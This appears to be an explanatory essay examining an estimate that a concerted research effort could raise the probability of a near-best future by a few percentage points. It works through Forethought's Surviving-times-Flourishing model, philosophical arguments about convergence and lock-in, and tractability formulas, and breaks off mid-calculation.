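# How much a concerted research effort could shift the probability of a near-best future, and how such estimates are made

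## The estimate and what its terms mean

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Its proponents have mostly worked on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters, reasoning that if civilisation dies out, everything that would have come later is lost. In August 2025 Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world might handle very rapid progress in AI, published a series of essays arguing for a different aim, which is to improve the futures in which humanity survives. The essays define a "near-best future" as an outcome at least 90% as valuable as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. Few people have given a numerical estimate of how much deliberate work could raise the probability of such an outcome.

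Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who works at Forethought, wrote in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (8 February 2026) that he "wouldn't be surprised" if a concerted research effort meaningfully changed the odds of a near-best future, "perhaps even by a few percentage points if sufficient effort was ...". He put the present odds "near one in ten", mainly because people might defer to AI systems that are better than humans at moral philosophy. He also estimated that around ten people (twelve elsewhere in the post) work specifically on raising those odds. He acknowledged that many others, such as campaigners for justice, may raise them in passing.

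The post doesn't show how Bentham's Bulldog arrived at the few percentage points. Before giving the estimate, he argues that so neglected a field should still offer easy gains, and he lists eleven proposals from Forethought's series. They include preventing AI-assisted coups, settling who may claim resources in space, putting expiry dates into agreements between states, and giving AI systems rights. He doesn't estimate the size of any proposal's effect. Nobody commented on the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so there is no explanation in the comments there either.

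His hedges affect what the number means. The sentence in the post reads most naturally as a statement about what could plausibly happen, so a reader who takes "a few points" as his average expectation inflates the estimate. For example, someone who gives a one-in-five chance to a shift of 3 points and a four-in-five chance to no shift would also not be surprised by 3 points, yet the shift they expect on average is 0.6 of a point.

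### Near-best, mostly-great, best feasible

The estimate's terms come from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in the Forethought series. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and the value of that future is the top of the scale, 100%. A near-best future, also called a eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

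The 99.99th percentile comes from a particular person's probability distribution, so the top of the scale varies from person to person. If there is a 10% chance of reaching at least 90% of the value at that percentile, then the top tenth of possible futures must be clustered near the top of the scale. Someone who thinks the very luckiest futures are a thousand times better than the merely lucky ones therefore cannot hold a baseline of one in ten. Anyone measuring a shift also has to fix the scale before the effort begins, because an effort that improved the very best outcomes would otherwise raise the threshold for "near-best".

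Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means for one future to have 90% of the value of another. A eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. By the same rule, a 2% chance of the best feasible future, with a 98% chance of extinction, is better than the certainty of a future worth only 1% as much as the best. "Better" here means better to hope for, and they note that one could still think it wrong to choose such a gamble on other people's behalf. The method requires a moral view that ranks every pair of prospects and satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility theory. On views that treat some futures as incomparable, "90% of the value" may have no meaning, and then neither does a shift in the probability of reaching it.

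A low percentage on this scale doesn't necessarily mean a bad world. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best is barren or hollow. Such a future could be far better than the world today, with real joy and freedom.

### Surviving times Flourishing

The claim about a few percentage points belongs to a larger argument about priorities, for which William MacAskill and Philip Trammell supplied a formal model. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) starts from the expected value of the future and splits it by whether humanity gets through this century:

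EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future given no survival)

Extinction has value 0, so if "no survival" meant only extinction, the second term would vanish. Many of the disasters that longtermists worry about would leave a future of slightly more than zero value, though (a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals is the usual example). The model therefore counts as non-survival any event by 2100 that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The second term is then negligible. There remains the chance of surviving later centuries, which the model treats as beyond anyone's influence and the same for every action under comparison, so it drops out as a constant. The result is

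EV(future) ≈ S × F

where S, Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, figures MacAskill describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible. Removing every risk to survival raises that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising F to 100% instead brings it to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would achieve the same gain as removing every risk to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

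F is an average value and the post's one in ten is a probability, and the two are easy to run together. If near-best futures count as 1, their probability given survival is p, and all other surviving futures are worth u on average, then

F = p + (1 − p) × u

Raising p by 3 points raises F by 3 × (1 − u) points, which is nearly 3 if the other futures are almost worthless and 1.5 if they are worth half as much as the best. F can also rise while p stays the same. On this scale, moving from a 10% future to a 20% future is as good as moving from 45% to 55%. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse described aiming at great futures as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, but it is a poor rule where the easiest improvements are in the middle of the range.

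The line between S and F is also partly a convention. If the surviving futures that miss the near-best are worth 1% each, they count as survival under the 0.1-point cut-off. With a 2-point cut-off, they would all count as existential catastrophes, and any work that makes a near-best future more likely would count as existential risk reduction, even though the probability of each future is the same. This example is close to the condition under which *Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought paper, finds an exclusive focus on existential risk justified, which is that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless.

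### A few percentage points of what

A move from 10% to 13% is a rise of 3 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms. The odds rise by 34%, from 1:9 to about 1:6.7. The move also closes about 3.3% of the 90-point shortfall from certainty, which is the measure Forethought prefers for comparing problems. Bentham's Bulldog specified "percentage points", but how ambitious the claim is still depends on the baseline. For someone who starts at 1%, the same 3 points would quadruple the chance.

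The post does not specify whether the probability is conditional on survival. Its "near one in ten" has no condition attached, but its worked example combines a 10% chance given survival with a 10% risk of extinction, which gives 9% overall. At those odds the difference is small, since a 3-point increase given survival is a 2.7-point increase overall. The distinction matters more when considering where the increase comes from. In the worked example, eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the overall probability of a near-best future from 9% to 10% even if survivors managed their affairs no better. Several of the eleven proposals, such as regulating AI for safety or stopping AI systems from scheming against their developers, would plausibly affect survival too, so a claim about the overall probability is easier to satisfy than one about the probability given survival.

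"A concerted research effort" refers to the whole undertaking, and its total effect is a poor guide to what one more researcher would add. If a thousand people together raised the probability by 3 percentage points, the average would be 0.003 points each. The eleventh person to enter the field might add far more than that average, and the thousandth far less.

The estimate also doesn't specify the size of the effort. "If sufficient effort was made" comes close to making the sentence true by definition, because an effort that didn't change the odds would not have been sufficient. To be testable, the claim would need a headcount or a budget, and a date. The date may matter more than the budget. According to Forethought, one of the strongest objections to this kind of work is that it may not produce results in time. AI safety took many years to grow into a field, and superintelligent AI could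 arrive before a new field has done the same. Forethought thinks the most neglected areas look comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

Researchers can design a treaty clause or a scheme for dividing up resources in space, but governments and companies would have to put it into force. The estimated shift of a few percentage points therefore depends on a series of decisions by other people, and the post gives no estimate for any of those decisions.

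### The toy model, recomputed

Bentham's Bulldog offers one calculation, which concerns the value of a shift rather than its likelihood. He supposes that there is a 10% chance of extinction, that survival would bring a 10% chance of a near-best future, and that every other future in which we survive is worth 1% as much as a near-best one. On these numbers, he writes, the risk of extinction reduces expected value as much as lowering the odds of a near-best future by 1.9% would. The correct figure is about 1.1 percentage points, or 1.2 if the probability of a near-best future is conditional on survival.

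The value of the future given survival is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

A 10% risk of extinction forfeits a tenth of it:

0.1 × 0.109 = 0.0109

Shifting probability from near-best futures to other surviving futures loses 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 of value per unit moved, so the fall that matches the extinction risk is 0.0109 / 0.99 = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points of overall probability. If the fall is in the probability given survival, it counts only in the 90% of cases where humanity survives, so the matching fall is 0.0109 / (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.0122, or 1.2 points. Reading his "1.9%" as a relative change widens the discrepancy, because the relative fall is about 12%. The slip may have come from valuing the other futures at 10% instead of 1%, which would give a value of 0.19 given survival and a loss of exactly 0.019.

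The correction helps his case. If the whole extinction risk costs only as much as 1.2 points of near-best probability, then a research effort that added 3 points would be worth more than abolishing the risk altogether. The gain from 3 points given survival is

0.9 × 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0267

which is about 2.5 times 0.0109. Point for point, raising the chance of a near-best future given survival is worth about eight times as much as lowering the risk of extinction. Even a shift of one basis point would be worth as much as cutting extinction risk by eight. This is why the size of the shift deserves an argument of its own: a claim thrown out in the last sentence of a blog post would, if true, put a field of about ten people ahead of the entire enterprise of preventing extinction.

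The factor of 2.5 is sensitive to its inputs, which are assumed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Bentham's Bulldog as putting the probability of extinction from misaligned AI at only 2.6%. MacAskill said in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that he puts the probability of non-survival a little below the 20% in his illustration, counting any lock-in to near-zero value as well as extinction. The table keeps the 10% chance of a near-best future given survival and varies the other two assumptions.

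| Extinction risk | Worth of other surviving futures | Value of removing the risk | Value of 3 more points given survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.0109 | 0.0267 | 2.5 |
| 2.6% | 1% | 0.0028 | 0.0289 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.0218 | 0.0238 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.0190 | 0.0243 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.0550 | 0.0135 | 0.2 |

If extinction risk is 10%, eliminating it is worth as much as a 3-point rise in the probability of a near-best future when the other surviving futures are worth about 15% of the best. If they are worth more than that, eliminating extinction risk is worth more. If an ordinary decent future captures half of what is possible, the 3-point rise is worth only a quarter as much as eliminating extinction risk.

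The toy model also treats the risk of extinction and the quality of the surviving world as unrelated, and Forethought gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk 20%. But if an intervention averts a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world is badly run, so the future it saves is worth just under 2% on average. Preventing catastrophe is then about a fifth as valuable as the averages suggest. Forethought acknowledges that the correlation could also run the other way. If computing power can yield far more capability than it does now, AI takeover is more likely, and the futures that escape it could be worth more.

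## Arguments about how likely a near-best future is and whether anyone can change that

People have to derive figures like the toy model's 10% chance of a near-best future, or its 1% value for the other surviving futures, from moral philosophy and guesses about how people and institutions will behave once AI has surpassed humans, because no data set contains them. Philosophical argument also gives some idea of how far anyone could raise the baseline probability of a near-best future.

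In the most developed argument, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill hold that near-best futures are a small target and that society as a whole probably won't converge on one. Their main hope is that people with different values will bargain their way to a future that most of them consider excellent.

### Whether the target is narrow

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a forum summary of an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" that would delight most people. In it, a hundred billion people live in peace and freedom, on Earth or beyond it, with nature restored and hardly any suffering among animals. The summary compares a guarantee of this world with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with the strong intuition that the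 guarantee is better, which would make common-sense utopia worth more than 10% of the best possible future.

One reason to think a near-best future is unlikely is that a future can go badly wrong in ways its inhabitants don't notice. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds might live far worse lives than they could have. But if the minds can vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values matter in their own right. Moorhouse and MacAskill list a dozen or so issues like this, many with no safe option. They treat the value of the future as the product of such factors, so a low score on any one makes the total much lower. These examples show how a pleasant world could fall far short of the best possible one, but not how often it would.

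A more systematic argument concerns how value grows with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it makes a mostly-great future very unlikely (say, below 1%) when people try no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes. Linear views, on which twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good, are fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think a few uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than the rest, so a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy but missed those uses would still achieve less than half of the best feasible value.

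If value has a ceiling, many possible futures could count as near-best, because a happy world of a hundred billion people might already come close to that ceiling. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Even a curve that flattens out is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice value would still rise roughly in proportion to what humanity adds. A ceiling therefore makes near-best futures common only if it applies to humanity's own contribution and is low.

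How the view combines good and bad things also matters. Let g be the quantity of goods in a future and b the quantity of bads. A view can value them separately, as f(g) + h(b), or jointly, as f(g − b), where f levels off at the ceiling and h(b) is negative. Suppose that one star system's worth of flourishing gets halfway to the ceiling, and that one star system's worth of misery subtracts the same amount. The reachable universe has roughly 10²² star systems. If a civilisation spread across all of them devotes one part in 10²² to bad things, the separate formula takes away half the maximum, and the future is no longer mostly great. Under the joint formula, the future stays close to the ceiling because the goods far outweigh the bads, so a wide range of futures would be mostly great.

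The joint formula has odd consequences. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of misery cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction, but adding a single common-sense utopia makes that future mostly great. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, a tiny chance of a horrific future also outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view tends to favour extinction. A commenter, OscarD, proposed a variant that multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump from one added utopia, but replied that it probably still favours extinction.

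These objections are serious, but a reader can accept them and still give wide-target views some credence, and even a little can greatly raise their estimate of how likely a near-best future is. Someone who gives such views 20% credence and thinks survivors would almost certainly hit a wide target should put at least 20% on a future that is near-best according to whichever moral view is correct. That is double the baseline of one in ten.

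Averaging value across moral views is harder still. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal credence in three views: an unbounded one, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future, and two bounded ones, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly great. They reject this method because it sets the best feasible future at 1 on every view. When astronomers began to realise, around the 1920s, that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using the method would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unbounded view more influence, but they don't draw any strong conclusion. Depending on the method, a decent future can be worth almost nothing or more than half as much as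 the best one, and no observation can settle which method to use.

### Whether people will converge on it

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design for flight. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to pursue it. If so, even a global dictator might bring about a mostly-great future.

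People already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, which help with almost any aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might have no room for friendship or knowledge. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

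The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy suggest that moral views improve over time, though people whose values come from that history will naturally judge that it went the right way. Many of these advances also depended on the wronged group campaigning for itself, which farmed chickens can't do and digital minds couldn't do if they were designed never to complain.

Another hopeful argument is that people who became millions of times richer might spend nearly everything on doing good, because selfish wants usually run out sooner than altruistic ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies. They add that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion that their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. But in the collected edition of the essays, they note that billionaires reinvest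 most of their income, so philanthropy may be 20–50% of what they actually spend. The higher figure seems at least as relevant, since the hopeful argument is about what people eventually do with their wealth.

Their main argument against convergence has two cases. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view is probably very strange, and people might learn it and not be motivated by it, or deliberately avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, people who start with different views have little reason to reach the same one. Even two utilitarians who both want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best, and each could lose most of what they value over a small disagreement.

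In this dilemma, though, convergence looks very unlikely if there are no objective moral truths but quite possible if there are, so a reader's pessimism should depend heavily on how likely they think such truths are. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't give a probability for either objective moral truths or convergence. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill says only that a near-best future is "very unlikely" by default if the target is narrow.

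### Trade and threats

Even if only a few people pursue the good, they might be able to bargain with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one person in a million, weighted by power. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse suggested that people who want the future to stay recognisably human might also be able to trade with people who would welcome radically different successors.

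Such bargains work because the parties want different things. Two groups with linear views may both want every galaxy, for incompatible purposes, so neither has much to offer the other. The result then depends on how much each group controls at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would be a tenth of the linear group. If resources were shared equally within that group, altruists would control at most a tenth of the total, and only some of them would hold the correct moral view. If that view is linear, and nobody else produces much that it values, the future is worth at most about 10% of the best.

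Threats could make bargaining do more harm than good. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. If bad things matter more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, then carrying out threats with even a small share of all resources could destroy most of the future's value. The table gives Forethought's judgements on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

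| The correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling; goods and bads count jointly; bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling; goods and bads count jointly; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Value has a ceiling; goods and bads count separately | Unlikely; value zero at best | Within reach |
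| Value is linear; bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, probably unlikely | Not through trade |
| Value is linear; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Not through trade |

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats in depth, and few people publish on them because discussing threats can make them more likely. If the table is right, preventing threats decides whether the future is near-best under two of the five kinds of view. Someone with a combined credence of 20% in those two would need the work to raise the chance of success under them by 15 percentage points to raise the overall chance by 3 points.

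Trade could also fail if a small group holds all the power and none of its members has the correct view, or if a majority bans something that a minority values highly.

MacAskill has changed his mind about what all this implies. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. After encountering some of these arguments he moved close to 10%, and after analysing them further he settled on 5–10%. These are estimates of Flourishing, and the essays give no probability for a near-best future. But a near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so if the other surviving futures are worth zero or more on average, the probability p of a near-best future given survival can't exceed a certain level:

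p ≤ F / 0.9

If F is between 5% and 10%, the upper limit on p is between 5.6% and 11%. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of one in ten is near the top of that range. It fits an F of 10% only if the remaining futures are worth about 1% or less, as they are in his toy model. MacAskill's first revision was about three times as large as the 3-point shift, and it came from argument alone. Uncertainty about the baseline is therefore larger than the effect people are trying to estimate.

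### How the baseline limits the shift

Effort can add little if survivors are almost certain to reach a near-best future anyway, and most efforts will fail if survivors almost never reach one. Raising the probability from 10% to 13% multiplies the odds by about 1.34. If an equally strong effort multiplied the odds by the same amount from any starting point, it would add about 7 percentage points to a baseline of 50%, but only 0.34 points to a baseline of 1%, 0.25 points to one of 99%, and about 0.003 points to one of 0.01%. Real efforts need not follow this rule, but it shows why a low baseline is a poor reason to expect large gains.

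Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, made a similar objection in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary. He argued that if the value of the future depends on very many factors, society will still get many of them wrong after any intervention. Raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible makes it ten times better but gains almost nothing. Shulman thought it more promising to protect futures that would otherwise go well, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims.

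MacAskill accepted the objection if society has to get a hundred factors right, but thought it might fail if there are only five. Effort could also help where society has already got all but one of them right, or could improve all the factors together. He and Moorhouse had already recommended acting as though humans, AI systems and even aliens would broadly converge under good conditions, partly because the future would then be worth more and good work would achieve more. Much of their hope therefore rests on the same scenarios as Shulman's.

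A moderate baseline probability doesn't guarantee that research could change it either. Someone might say one in ten because they give 10% credence to the view that everyone eventually converges on the good whatever happens, and 90% to the view that nobody ever does. On either view, research changes nothing. Someone else might give the same estimate because they think the outcome depends on a few decisions that could easily go either way, so they have reason to think research could help.

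### Lock-in and fading effects

Effort made now can change the long-run odds only if its effects last, and many people doubt that they would. Empires, laws and religions come and go, and over millions of years today's choices might leave no trace, whereas extinction is permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that history has been so changeable for specific reasons, which advanced AI could remove.

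Rulers have always died, for example, and they have never fully controlled their successors' values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at nearly all intellectual work, could overcome both limits. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and armed forces. That power could store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way. Rulers might also live on as digital minds, or design citizens who would never want to rebel.

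Upheaval from outside could stop as well. No new technology would upset the balance of power once people had invented everything there was to invent. Conquest might end if the distances between stars made star systems easy to defend, and then whoever claimed one first could keep it for good. A government could also gain permanent control in stages. Ten secure years might be enough to secure another twenty, and those twenty another forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

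He thinks it "reasonably likely" that events within our lifetimes will have effects of this kind. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in August 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, and he thinks it more likely than not that a burst of technological and industrial growth will follow. In a summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he gives an over one in three chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) starts within ten years. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Guive Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction.

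None of these figures is the probability of a lock-in that researchers could improve. The mechanisms for lock-in are also speculative. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, an older post on the blog Cold Takes, the author called his own earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, has since examined AGI-enforced institutions at length, but it mainly argues that they would be possible. To support the claim that people would use AGI this way, MacAskill relies on how often rulers and religions have tried to entrench themselves.

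MacAskill also questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he gives a better than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. Taking both figures as 50%, the chance that it stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it first appears.

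The objection also undercuts work on preventing AI takeover. AI systems that seized power would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who thinks takeover is worth preventing already believes that events this century can predictably affect the quality of a distant civilisation. A consistent sceptic could give up on preventing takeover too. Lasting effects are also useful only to someone who can tell whether they will be good or bad. A treaty that holds for a billion years is a disaster if its terms are bad, and the lock-in mechanisms don't determine whether the terms are good.

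MacAskill's overall estimate is that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't convert this into percentage points, but a simple case shows the scale. Give near-best futures a value of 1 and a probability of 10%, and give all others a value of 0. The variance is

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

If events this century remove a third of the variance in whether the future is near-best, the probability of a near-best future will move away from 10% with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points (a variance of 0.03). In most cases it would fall towards zero, and occasionally it would rise a long way. If half of that variance comes from events other than extinction and takeover, their standard deviation is about 12 points. A deliberate shift of 3 points would be a quarter of that, so the claim from Bentham's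 Bulldog is ambitious but not absurd. However, the 12 points include the effects of every government, company and accident, and the estimate behind them is one philosopher's judgement.

### Adding value without reaching the threshold

MacAskill and Assadi offer a way to separate improving the future from merely securing it. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which a person wastes the time or money at their disposal. The difference in expected value is

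EV(x) − EV(b) = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and with the baseline, respectively. Kx and Kb are the corresponding expected values of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, where catastrophe is assigned a value of zero. (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. Px(Kx − Kb) is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making a future without catastrophe better.

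They use the example of a world in which terrorists with bioweapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make the future 5% worse by locking in more authoritarian rule. With Kb set at 1, the sum is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government does more harm than good, even though it eliminates the threat of extinction. It would still be the right choice under Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

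Maxipok would be sound if futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other extremely good, and if no action could move a future outside them. Trajectory impact would then always be small. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to expect such clusters. Convergence and a low ceiling on value face the objections above. The remaining reason is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a future without it is worth almost nothing. They make this precise by asking whether the other positive uses are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the best.

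The evidence they offer is thin and points both ways, and they remain agnostic. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, so the upper tail may be very long. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and most people in MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls refused a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This agnosticism counts against the toy model, which depends on other surviving futures being worth very little. If typical uses of resources are worth 20% of the best, a near-best future can be a narrow target even though the futures that miss it still have considerable value.

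Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, the people who pursue it may control only part of the universe. If they hold 20% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 20% of the best possible one, and if they hold 60%, it is worth about 60%. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that a continuous range of outcomes is more plausible than two clusters.

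Suppose a research effort raises that group's share from 20% to 25%. The future gains 5 points of value, as much as it would from a 5-point rise in the chance of a perfect future over a worthless one, but a near-best future is no more likely than before. The probability of a near-best future can also rise by much more than the expected value does. Replacing a 3% chance of a future worth 89% with a 3% chance of one worth 91% raises that probability by 3 points but adds only 0.06 of a point of value (0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006). Whether Bentham's Bulldog is right about the few percentage points therefore doesn't settle whether the research is worth doing.

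MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. If other futures are almost worthless, raising the probability of a near-best future from 10% to 13% increases expected value by about 30%, which is 300 times that threshold.

### What size of effect the arguments support

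*Convergence and Compromise* contains the essays' only figure for what one person might achieve. As part of an argument against seeking personal power, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that humans, AI systems and aliens would broadly converge, with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%. They think a person who spent a whole career on the problem could raise Flourishing by over one part in a million, but don't show how they reached that figure.

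One part in a million is a hundredth of a basis point. At exactly that rate, and with no diminishing returns, raising Flourishing by 3 points would take

0.03 / 0.000001 = 30,000 careers

A field of a thousand people would add a tenth of a point, and each person would have to achieve thirty times as much for the field to add 3 points. The estimate is a minimum, so an effect that large is possible, but the estimate isn't evidence for it. MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against working on better futures, and they are the reason he isn't confident that this work should take priority over survival.

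These arguments lack a step connecting an amount of work to a change in the odds. Someone could accept that a near-best future is a narrow target, that trade might reach it and that lock-in is coming, and still have no idea whether a thousand researchers would raise its probability by 3 percentage points or by 0.003.

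## Calculations from the returns to additional effort

Grantmakers comparing unsolved problems face the same gap, and many deal with it by breaking the effect of extra work into parts that are easier to guess separately. Forethought has applied this method to Flourishing, though only to compare it with Surviving. With a few more assumptions, the same guesses imply how many people it would take to raise the probability of a near-best future by 3 percentage points.

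### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created the method, and a careers-advice nonprofit later turned it into the formula in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The good that one more person does is the product of three ratios:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

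The three factors are the problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because one more person is a 10% increase in a field of ten but a 0.01% increase in a field of ten thousand. 80,000 Hours measures tractability as the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve, with scores from 100% to 0.01%. When it adopted this measure, it suggested 10–100% for problems where progress is easy and about 1% where it is slow.

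The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any problem at all. As Moorhouse points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, this also means that it reveals nothing by itself about what further work would achieve. It needs an assumption about how tractability changes as a field grows, and the usual one is that it stays the same. In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, defined tractability as an elasticity, meaning the proportion of a solution that a proportional increase in work brings. If q is the share of the problem solved, R the resources spent and t the elasticity, then

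dq/dR = t / R

and, if t is constant,

q = t × ln(R) + constant

Each doubling of R then adds the same amount, t × ln 2, to q. This assumption of logarithmic returns makes the first few people in a field very valuable and the thousandth much less so. Any estimate of how many people a 3-point shift would take depends on it.

### Why each doubling might bring equal progress

Cotton-Barratt offers two justifications for logarithmic returns, one for single problems and one for whole fields. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he considers tasks so unfamiliar that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work they need, such as proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of work needed to solve it completely, and that any less work achieves nothing.

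To count as this ignorant, a person must not give more than a 30% chance to D lying in any one tenfold range, such as between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years. Their probabilities must therefore be spread widely over the orders of magnitude, and Cotton-Barratt approximates them with a flat distribution on a logarithmic scale. If the lowest plausible difficulty is x and the highest is y, the chance that z resources are enough is

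P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling the resources from z to 2z raises this chance by

ln(2z/x) / ln(y/x) − ln(z/x) / ln(y/x) = ln 2 / ln(y/x)

The result doesn't depend on z, so doubling the effort has the same expected benefit from any starting level. Progress on the actual problem may come in one sudden jump, but the expected returns are smooth and logarithmic because nobody knows how much effort it will take to reach the jump.

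The 30% condition also gives a rough size for the effect. If the distribution is flat, with 30% in each tenfold range, then a doubling covers 0.3 of a range and brings a 9% chance of success. People who use the method often treat 10% per doubling as typical of an ordinary problem, which is close to what someone should expect if they know that a problem can be solved and almost nothing else about it.

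In practice they may not know that it is soluble. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, adds p, the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y, and arrives at a tractability of

p / ln(y/z)

where z is the spending so far. For nuclear fusion, he supposes a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. With annual spending of $5 billion and annual benefits of $1,000 billion, each extra dollar of research brings

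(1,000 / 5) × (0.5 / ln 100) ≈ $22

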